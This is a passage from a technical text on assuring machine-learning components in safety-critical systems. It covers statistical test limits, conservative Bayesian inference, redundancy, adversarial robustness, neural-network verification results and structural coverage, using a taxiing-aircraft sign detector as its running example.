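Here *n* is the number of independent samples and ε is the tolerated difference. For the right-hand side to be at most δ, testers need *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Pai sets δ to 1 in 1,000 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124. The minimum is therefore ln(2000) / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 samples.

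Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, so it requires more data than most cases need. Pai suggests a normal approximation as one alternative, which would require about 6,800 samples for a miss rate near 0.1 at the same confidence.

Either way, the samples have to be independent, and twelve images of the same sign are not. Testers who collected 26,393 images at twelve per sign would have only about 2,200 signs. In the example with hard signs, the measured miss rate per image would probably be close to 0.1, and the model would seem acceptable. But if the testers ran the same images through the whole component and counted missed signs instead of missed images, they would expect to find about 19, where the objective allows fewer than one on average.

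Passing the test at the level of signs takes more data. If the component misses a sign with probability *q*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Testers usually want an unacceptable component to have at most a 5% chance of passing. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives a simple rule:

**Failure-free trials needed ≈ 3 / target failure rate**

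For a target of 2 in 10,000, the component has to handle about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a miss. If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one miss, they need about 23,700 encounters. Hoeffding's bound is impractical here because estimating the rate to within 1 in 10,000 would take about 380 million encounters.

A component that only just meets the target, missing exactly 2 signs in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If a component's model has a miss rate of 0.1 and its errors are independent, the component misses 1 sign in 20,000 and passes just under half the time. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need a component with a miss rate many times lower than the target.

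### Demonstrating the safety of cars by driving them

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, a US research institute, applied the same rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

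A real fleet would probably have some fatal accidents, and estimating its death rate to within 20% takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because deaths would be rarer. Testing works much better for more common events such as injuries. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

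Jones (2025) criticises the choice of a hundred cars in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, and calls the resulting 400-year figure "just silly". He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months.

The objection's arithmetic is right, but a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is no longer a test before release. Kalra and Paddock were asking whether driving can establish safety before the public uses the cars. Strigini, whom Jones quotes defending their argument, adds that the calculation assumes neither the car nor its use changes during the test. He accepts that this is normally false, but considers the calculation useful because it shows how much evidence a claim would need even in the best conditions.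 Freezing the model removes one source of change until its developers retrain it.

### Why testing cannot show the lowest failure rates

The table applies the rule of three to the aviation limit for each severity of failure. It gives the hours of flight without a failure that would support each limit with 95% confidence.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one aircraft | Time with 100 aircraft flying day and night |
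|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

Testing can therefore provide most of the safety evidence for Pai's sign detector, whose failures have minor consequences, but almost none for a model whose failure could be catastrophic.

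Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose allowed probability of failure is 1 in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be 10 billion hours, so even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

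Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether developers could do better by extrapolating from the faults they had already fixed. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its developers removed six faults. A curve fitted to these figures predicted that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs per second, finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps for systems that seldom receive an input, but a flight control system receives ten or more every second.

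Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts out knowing nothing, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore supports a median time to failure of a thousand hours. To claim a median of a million hours after such a test, the assessor must have believed before the test that it was roughly that long.

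They did not think the targets themselves were unreasonable. A rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they found that much faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is correct. For a learned vision component, another doubt is whether the simulated images resemble real ones closely enough. Ten billion simulated encounters with a sign add little evidence of safety if the simulator never produces the kind of glare that makes the model fail.

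How low a failure probability engineers can demonstrate for software depends on the system, the available evidence and general experience with systems of that kind. Littlewood and Strigini set no fixed limit in their first paper, and they also objected to the common reading that no software can credibly claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand.

Some engineers conclude from the argument that they should drop failure probabilities for software, because nobody can verify them. Others use it to defend the aviation practice of certifying software by its development process. Littlewood and Strigini reject both conclusions. In their view, a process is worth following only if it makes dangerous failures less likely, and someone has to show by how much. Their position seems especially strong for learned components, for which the usual process evidence is weaker. Developers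 of these components therefore need measured failure rates more, and they can obtain them for minor failures and some major ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone is not enough, an assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine it with other reasons for confidence. This normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could defend one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can justify. The method then finds the prior that fits those statements and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

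Suppose the assessor is willing to say only that the failure rate is at or below a design goal ε with probability θ, and wants to show that it does not exceed a limit *L*. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above *L*, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of surviving the test. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

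**θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *L*)^*n*]**

For the sign detector, let the limit *L* be 2 in 10,000 and the design goal ε be 1 in 20,000. If prior evidence makes the assessor 90% confident that the detector meets the design goal, about 5,000 encounters without a missed sign raise confidence in the limit to 95%. Weaker prior evidence means more encounters are needed: about 10,400 at 80% prior confidence and about 19,600 at 50%, which is more than the 15,000 required by the classical rule.

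Suppose an assessor is already 90% confident that a system's failure rate is ten times better than the limit of one failure per billion hours. The assessor would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit, which is too many to be practical.

Much therefore depends on the source of the prior confidence. One source is the developer's record with similar products. For an assessor with no other information, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next project succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in *n* projects. Ten successes give 92%. But each success has to be a product that demonstrably met its target, and the new product has to resemble the old ones. A developer may have no such record for a new type of neural network.

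Confidence in software can also come from the possibility that it contains no faults at all, and Littlewood and Strigini consider good development practice to be evidence of this. The belief is useful because a fault-free program never fails, however long it runs. An assessor cannot believe this of a model like the sign detector, which may miss one image in ten and still meet its requirement. The assessor could at most hope that the complete component never misses a sign within its ODD.

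Correlated errors also affect the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests whose outcomes may depend on each other. It uses two unknown quantities, the probability that an execution fails and the probability that it fails if the previous one did. If, for example, a missed image is followed by another 99% of the time, misses come in long runs with long gaps between them. Testers who count single images then need about a hundred times as many failure-free images to support the same miss rate as they would if misses were independent.

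Researchers have also applied the method to gradual deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with limited operation and expands it as safe operation accumulates. At each stage, the assessor calculates a conservative probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. This requires less evidence than a claim about the fleet's whole life, but the public bears some of the risk while the evidence accumulates. Other work lets an assessor carry over some confidence from an old version of the software if there are grounds to believe that the new one is an improvement. For a retrained network, the assessor would need evidence of that improvement, since retraining can make some outputs worse while improving the average.

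### Reliability models based on an operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) combines such a profile with measurements of robustness to small changes in the input. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) develops the approach further and connects it to a safety argument.

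The idea is to divide the possible inputs into small regions. For each region, the assessor estimates how often operational inputs fall into it and what share of the region the model gets wrong. This gives a coarser version of Pai's formula for the probability of failure:

**P(failure) = Σ (probability of the region) × (share of the region that the model gets wrong)**

In a simple example, the sign detector's images fall into three coarse regions. Clear daylight accounts for 90% of images and the model misses 5% of them, rain accounts for 9% with a miss rate of 30%, and low sun accounts for 1% with a miss rate of 70%. The overall miss rate is 0.045 + 0.027 + 0.007, or 0.079. If the aircraft moves to an airport where low sun accounts for 10% of images and daylight for 81%, the assessor only has to change the weights to get the new rate of 0.138. The model would no longer meet the requirement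 of 0.1, which the assessor could not have calculated from the overall miss rate alone.

This approach makes better use of a given amount of data than treating all inputs alike, because testers can concentrate on the regions that contribute most to the total. Its main difficulty is the number of regions. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions, and splitting each once would produce 2^10,000 regions, so assessors have to work with a simplified description of the images. The result then depends on whether the model performs similarly on inputs in the same region. Assessors must also estimate the operational profile, and their estimates are least certain for its rarest parts.

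Pai notes that Dong and colleagues begin with a trained model and calculate how reliable it is, while he begins with the safety objective and calculates how reliable the model must be. The two methods complement each other because a developer needs both a target and a way to check whether the model meets it, but neither makes it possible to measure a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

### Redundancy

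The remaining option is to design the system so that the learned component does not need such a low failure rate. If two independent channels must both fail before an accident happens, each can fail far more often than the whole system. A target of 1 in a billion becomes about 1 in 32,000 for each channel, which testing can support.

The probability of a system failure depends heavily on whether redundant programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three programs that vote once per second, each failing once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the probability of a system failure in one hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they do not, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

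Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of the assumption that program versions fail independently, in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini conclude from this and similar experiments that diverse programs are more reliable than single ones, but by much less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

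Engineers also cannot verify independence by running the channels side by side. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of running them. The testers might then assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate of once in 10 billion hours, a thousand times lower than the true rate.

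For the taxiing aircraft, the second channel is the pilot, and glare affects both the pilot and the camera. In the earlier example, 1% of signs are hard and the component misses 88% of them. If the pilot misses 1 in 1,000 ordinary signs and 1 in 10 hard ones, multiplying the two average failure rates gives about 18 signs per million missed by both. The correct figure is about 880, roughly 50 times higher, because both tend to fail on the same signs.

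A second camera with another network trained on the same images would probably have this weakness too. A better second system would use information that low sun does not affect, such as a satellite position compared with a map of the airport. Developers would still have to look for shared causes of failure, such as an airport whose map is outdated and whose new signs are missing from the training data.

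Littlewood and Strigini favour designs that rely less on software. They cite 1991 draft guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody could assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The same rule would suit learned components, with the limit set by the failure probability that developers have demonstrated for each one. For the sign detector, after 15,000 encounters without a miss, the limit would be 2 in 10,000.

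## Robustness: what is disturbed, by how much, and what is guaranteed

A failure rate measured in testing holds only while the inputs in service resemble the test inputs. Robustness concerns how a model behaves when inputs are disturbed, degraded or unusual. Engineers use the word for three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

- **Resistance to worst-case small perturbations.** The input changes very little, often too little for a person to notice, but in the most harmful way possible. An attacker may have designed the change.
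- **Resistance to natural degradation.** Rain, blur, a scratched lens or a failing sensor spoils the input. These changes are often large and obvious, but nobody chose them to cause an error.
- **Acceptable behaviour at the edge of the ODD.** The camera works properly, but conditions are at the limit of what the designers allowed for, such as a sign seen at dusk from the full 85 metres. Here it may be acceptable for the component to abstain and alert the crew.

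Most of the mathematics concerns small perturbations, while most of the disturbances that an aircraft or car meets are natural degradation.

### Local robustness defined

A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of *x*:

**f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε**

The set of inputs within that distance is called a ball, and ε is its radius. The ball's shape depends on how the tester measures distance. Under the maximum norm, ε limits the change to each pixel separately, so all pixels may change by up to ε at once. Under the Euclidean norm, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others may change.

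A regressor's output normally changes a little whenever its input does. The definition therefore limits the output change to a constant *K* times the input change:

**|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖ for every x′ in the ball**

A small *K* is not always better. Suppose the braking estimator calculates braking distance from a measured speed. At 15.4 metres per second, each extra metre per second adds about 2.6 metres to the true braking distance on a dry surface and about 5.1 metres on the slippery surface. An estimator that satisfied *K* = 1 would be very stable, but it would underestimate the effect of extra speed.

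Both definitions also apply to a single output of a neural controller, but they do not cover how its outputs change later inputs, which requires analysing the closed loop.

### Attacks

An attack searches the ball for an input on which the model fails. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe this as an optimisation problem:

**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

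Here δ is the change to the input, *y* is the right answer, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from *y*. A common method, projected gradient descent, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and brings the image back into the ball if the step took it outside. It repeats this many times from several random starting points.

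Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is correct throughout the ball around the input. Suppose the sign detector labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, but for 300 of those an attack finds a point in the ball that the detector mislabels. Its robust accuracy is then at most 65%. This is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find such points for another 50 images and lower the figure to 60%.

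Weak attacks can therefore make a model look better than it is. Schweighofer and colleagues note that defences are still weak against attacks designed to defeat them. They describe the audits of TÜV Austria, a certification company, which require an assessment of possible attacks and defences, and a test with current attack methods suited to the application. The auditors also generally expect a meaningful measure of distance between inputs.

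An attack designed for one model often works on another trained for the same task. This is another reason to doubt that a second network trained on the same images would be an independent channel.

Public leaderboards reduce the problem of weak attacks by running the same set of strong attacks on every model. The best known is RobustBench. One of its standard tests uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets each pixel change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reported a robust accuracy of about 74% on this test, when the best accuracy on unaltered images was close to 100%. It also estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the attacked images no longer fit their original label.

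### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove that the ball contains no error. It calculates with ranges of values instead of single inputs.

Consider a network with one input *x*, which a disturbance can move anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, whose outputs are max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The network subtracts both from 1.5 and reports a sign if the resulting score is positive. A verifier could proceed as follows:

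1. It calculates the range of each neuron. Both lie between 0 and 1.
2. It combines these ranges. If both neurons could equal 1 together, the score would be −0.5, so the verifier can only conclude that the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This proves nothing.
3. It splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the second neuron is 0 and the score is at least 0.5. If *x* is negative, the first neuron is 0 and the score is again at least 0.5.
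4. The score is positive in both cases, so the network reports a sign for every *x* in the range.

The ranges in step 2 were too wide because they ignored that the two neurons are never active together. Splitting restored that information, but each neuron that might be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could in principle need 2^300 cases. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds that retain some of the relations between neurons, so they need fewer splits, and they process many cases at once on graphics processors. Several run an attack first, since a single counterexample disproves the property. If time runs out before the verifier finds a proof or a counterexample, the property remains undecided.

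### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP, in which each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports seven ranked tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen. The tool α,β-CROWN won both years. In the main track of 2026, it proved 1,982 of 3,373 properties, found valid counterexamples to 1,182 and left 208 undecided. The judges rejected its answer on the remaining one.

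The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Network's task | Parameters | Disturbance or input region | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Mainly changes of 5% to 40% in some sensor inputs | 45 | 17 | 0 |
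| Small photographs, vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 on every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects seen by a robot | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements of around 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 brightness levels on every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

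Verification of small networks has improved considerably. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, single checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each. Seven tools decided all 62 properties of the remaining-life networks, which are regressors that Collins Aerospace supplied as a realistic case for future avionics. These properties included limits on how the estimate may change when sensor values do.

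The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters but none for the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundred times smaller. The designers of the traffic-sign networks restricted most or all of the parameters to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy, as developers of embedded hardware might. The best of these networks recognises 96% of German signs correctly in an ordinary test.

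These counts reflect the tools more than the networks' robustness. For some benchmarks, the designers removed images that were too easy to verify or on which an attack had already succeeded. Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of an ordinary test set that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound.

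Ladner and colleagues report such figures for networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, one network classified 83.5% of 10,000 images correctly. The verifier proved robustness to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel for 66.0% of the images and reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. The robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the verifier proved robustness for 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided, which gives a range of 60.3% to 74.6%. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

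At 8/255, the better of two networks had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Training for provable robustness usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and the reduction grows with the size of the disturbance. CIFAR-10 is a different task from detecting a single type of sign, but these figures are far below the 90% that the taxiing aircraft needs.

### Errors in the verifiers

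A verifier is a program and can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and subtracts 150 for an incorrect one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, had 94 answers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because no other tool produced a counterexample. Its results may well have been correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed images for which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose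 faulty verifiers. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Until 2025, the judges accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted disturbance, so they could in principle accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same property. The 2026 rules no longer allow this, but results very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. A proof about a model on a workstation may therefore not hold for the converted model on the aircraft's computer.

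### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most frequent label. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the most frequent label with a probability of at least *p*, which must exceed one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within the Euclidean radius

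**R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)**

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58.

More noise does not always give a larger radius. If doubling σ to 0.5 makes the network less reliable and lowers *p* to 0.85, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

The developer has to estimate *p* from samples. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 of being wrong. This probability comes only from the random noise used in the calculation and does not measure how often the model fails in operation.

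The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the developer would have to install that version. With 100 noisy copies per image, the sign detector would run its network 1,000 times a second instead of ten. Even then, the output would depend on random samples, which complicates the assumption that a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input.

### Testing natural degradation

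For natural degradation, testers usually apply realistic disturbances and count the errors. The best-known benchmark is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and digital compression, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. To produce the summary score, testers average the model's errors over the five levels for each type, divide by an older network's errors on the same type, and average the results across all types.

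Such an average can differ greatly from the failure rate in operation. Suppose the sign detector misses 7% of clear images, and 8%, 9%, 12%, 25% and 56% at five increasing levels of blur. The average over the five levels is 22%. If 90% of images in service are clear and the five levels make up 6%, 2.5%, 1%, 0.4% and 0.1%, the detector misses only 7.3% overall. Neither average shows that the detector exceeds the 10% limit from the third level upwards. The five separate results are more useful because they show where the ODD should end.

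A model can also lose accuracy on undamaged images. Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of the traffic-sign networks on signs from other countries, limited to sign types that also occur in Germany. The network that recognised 96% of German signs recognised 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones. A drop like this would not show up in a test that only added noise or blur to German images. Schweighofer and colleagues cite a similar result for photographs, where leading models lost accuracy on new test images even though these were collected by the original procedure.

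### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series of standards for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021), a technical report, classifies the methods as statistical, formal or empirical. It describes a process in which the assessor states a robustness goal, plans and runs tests, and decides whether the results meet it. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods and four kinds of property: whether the output stays the same over a set of inputs, how much it varies, which inputs influence it most, and which states the system can reach.

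Neither part sets a radius or a pass mark for all applications. Two developers could follow the same process for disturbances of very different sizes, so a statement that a network "meets its robustness goal" means little unless the goal is also stated.

### From a certificate to a safety claim

Suppose a developer proves that the sign detector is locally robust at every image in a test set. To conclude that it will detect signs reliably in service, the developer needs three further premises:

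1. The balls contain the disturbances that occur in operation.
2. The test images represent the images that occur in operation.
3. The detector's answers on the undisturbed test images are right.

**The size of real disturbances.** Natural disturbances are usually much larger than the certified balls. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.58 from the smoothing example allows each pixel to change by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly. A raindrop that changes 100 pixels by 0.3 each has a Euclidean size of 3, about five times the radius. Haze that brightens every pixel by 0.1 has a size of 10, about 17 times the radius.

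The certified camera movements are also tiny, around 0.01 millimetres in the indoor benchmark. At ten images a second, the taxiing aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images, 150,000 times as far.

Developers can describe a disturbance by its physical cause instead of by pixel changes. In one competition benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits and passes them to a classifier. The verifier tries to prove properties over a range of the second network's settings. The best tools decided all 72 cases and proved 64. This method is closer to natural degradation, but the proof covers only the images that the second network can produce. To apply it to rain on a lens, developers would have to show that the simulated drops resemble real ones.

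**How well the test images represent operation.** A proof covers infinitely many inputs in a ball around each test image, but a new image from the aircraft's camera will almost never lie in any of these balls, so the developer still has to infer from the test images to the rest of the ODD. To claim with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 images in service lacks the property, the developer needs about 30,000 independent test images and a proof for each. An ordinary failure-free test would need the same number of images, although a proof establishes more about each one.

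Local robustness compares the model's answers with each other, so it does not show whether the original answer was right. A detector that always answers "no sign" is robust at every radius. In a more realistic case, low sun hides a sign from the camera, and the network answers "no sign" on 99% of the noisy copies. The formula gives this wrong answer a certified radius of 0.58, the same radius a correct answer would get at 99%. If the aircraft's computer calculated this radius during taxiing, a large value would make the mistake look trustworthy.

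Certified accuracy avoids this problem on test data because it counts only correct answers, but in service the correct labels are not available. Even when a model's answer is correct at the centre of the ball, it may be wrong elsewhere in it, as with the attacked photographs that no longer fit their labels, and a model that keeps its answer there is robust but wrong.

A proof of local robustness is therefore good evidence that the model has no abrupt errors close to the tested images. It supports a safety claim only together with a measured error rate and evidence about the real disturbances, and for vision components the claim depends mostly on that additional evidence.

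### Robustness as performance under stated conditions

Some safety researchers conclude that robustness should not be a separate attribute at all. For Pai, failures on abnormal inputs point to gaps in the ODD, just as engineers of conventional aviation software treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. He therefore proposes to divide the generalisation error into two parts:

**total error = error from robustness failures + error on other unseen inputs**

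Pai leaves the method for measuring the robustness part to future work. The sum fits his failure-probability formula well, but it gives little protection in rare conditions. In his example, the total may be at most 0.124, so if other inputs account for 0.09, robustness failures may contribute 0.034. If 5% of images are disturbed, the model could miss 68% of them and stay within the limit. At that rate, even if errors were independent, the component would fail to confirm about 85% of the signs in those conditions.

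A separate limit for each condition prevents this. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose such a scheme in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, a position paper on car cameras. They consider performance and robustness inseparable. Each requirement specifies what the model must achieve and the set of conditions under which it must achieve it. In this scheme, robustness is the range of those conditions. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under all the listed conditions.

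The conditions come from a list of faults and disturbances that affect cameras, such as misaligned lenses, ageing electronics, scratches, low light and electromagnetic interference. Experts define a few possible states for each one, and the developers combine these states into tables of situations to cover.

This is more useful to a safety engineer than a radius in pixel space, because each condition has a physical cause that someone can look for, prevent or exclude. But Shahbeigi and colleagues report no experiments. Their example gives a scratched lens three states, in which the scratches are insignificant, tolerable for the model, or bad enough to impair detection. If developers define the worst state as the one in which the model fails, no model can meet a requirement that covers that state, and a better model would change which scratches belong in it. The states should be defined by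 something measurable, such as the share of the lens that scratches cover.

They also leave out faults that only slow the camera down or drop frames, since these don't change the content of an image. Leaving them out would be a mistake for the sign detector, which needs six detections in twelve images. If half of the images are lost, it must detect the sign in all six that remain.

### The case for worst-case guarantees

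Ladner and colleagues, by contrast, consider formal guarantees essential for certifying networks in safety-critical systems, and point out that good average performance does not provide them.

One reason to agree is that a list of conditions contains only what its writers thought of. Between two tested levels of blur, a network might fail on a combination of pixel values that no one tested. A verifier or a strong attack searches for such cases. The traffic-sign results show that they exist, since 36 of 45 attempts ended in a counterexample. In at least some of the balls, the disturbances were too small for a driver to notice.

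Deliberate attacks are another reason to consider the worst case. Pai's formula weights each error by how often the input occurs, but an attacker who knows that a rare input works can make it common. Pai assumes that no such manipulation reaches the detector. If that assumption fails, past frequencies are a poor guide to the risk, and the worst case an attacker can produce matters more than the average.

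The argument for proofs is most convincing for networks with few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed rather than only small balls around test points. Within those ranges, the developer needs neither test inputs nor an estimate of how often each input occurs. The developer can also specify directly which advice would be wrong, instead of using the network's own answer as the reference.

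A camera image has thousands of inputs, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels contain a sign. Developers of the sign detector should therefore set a miss-rate limit for each kind of degradation and check that the detector meets it on real or well-validated images. Attacks and local proofs are worth adding, mainly to find abrupt errors that those tests would miss. For collision avoidance or remaining-life prediction, where a few measured quantities describe the situation, developers can reasonably aim for proofs over the whole ODD.

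## Structural coverage of neural networks

Proofs cover too little of what a camera-based component has to do, so its developers rely mainly on tests and need to know when they have tested enough. For conventional software, engineers judge this partly by structural coverage, the share of a program's internal elements that the tests exercise. Since 2017, researchers have proposed about a dozen versions of this measure for neural networks.

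### What coverage does for conventional software

DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, ties the coverage criterion to the development assurance level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, a point where the program chooses between two paths. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each true-or-false condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

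Suppose the sign detector's software warns the crew if the model has detected a sign in at least six images *and* the aircraft is moving. Three tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | At least six detections | Aircraft moving | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the number of detections, and tests 1 and 3 only in whether the aircraft is moving, so each condition has changed the outcome by itself. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the faulty program would still pass a pair of tests chosen only to produce both outcomes, such as test 1 and a stationary aircraft with no detections. Tests 2 and 3 would expose the mistake because the program would wrongly warn in both. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of conditions. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives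 an example with three conditions that needs only four tests.

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests exercise. Unexercised code may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that serves no requirement, such as a leftover routine that switches off warnings during maintenance. The measurement is valuable mainly because it reveals these problems.

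Coverage does not show that the exercised code is correct. If the programmer wrote "at least five" instead of "at least six", tests with ten detections and with two would still pass and achieve full MC/DC. If the programmer forgot a requirement that the software must not warn a crew that is already braking, coverage cannot reveal the omission because there is no code to exercise.

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network because a single image may execute nearly all of the code. Researchers have measured coverage of the neurons instead. A common type of neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

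### Criteria for neurons

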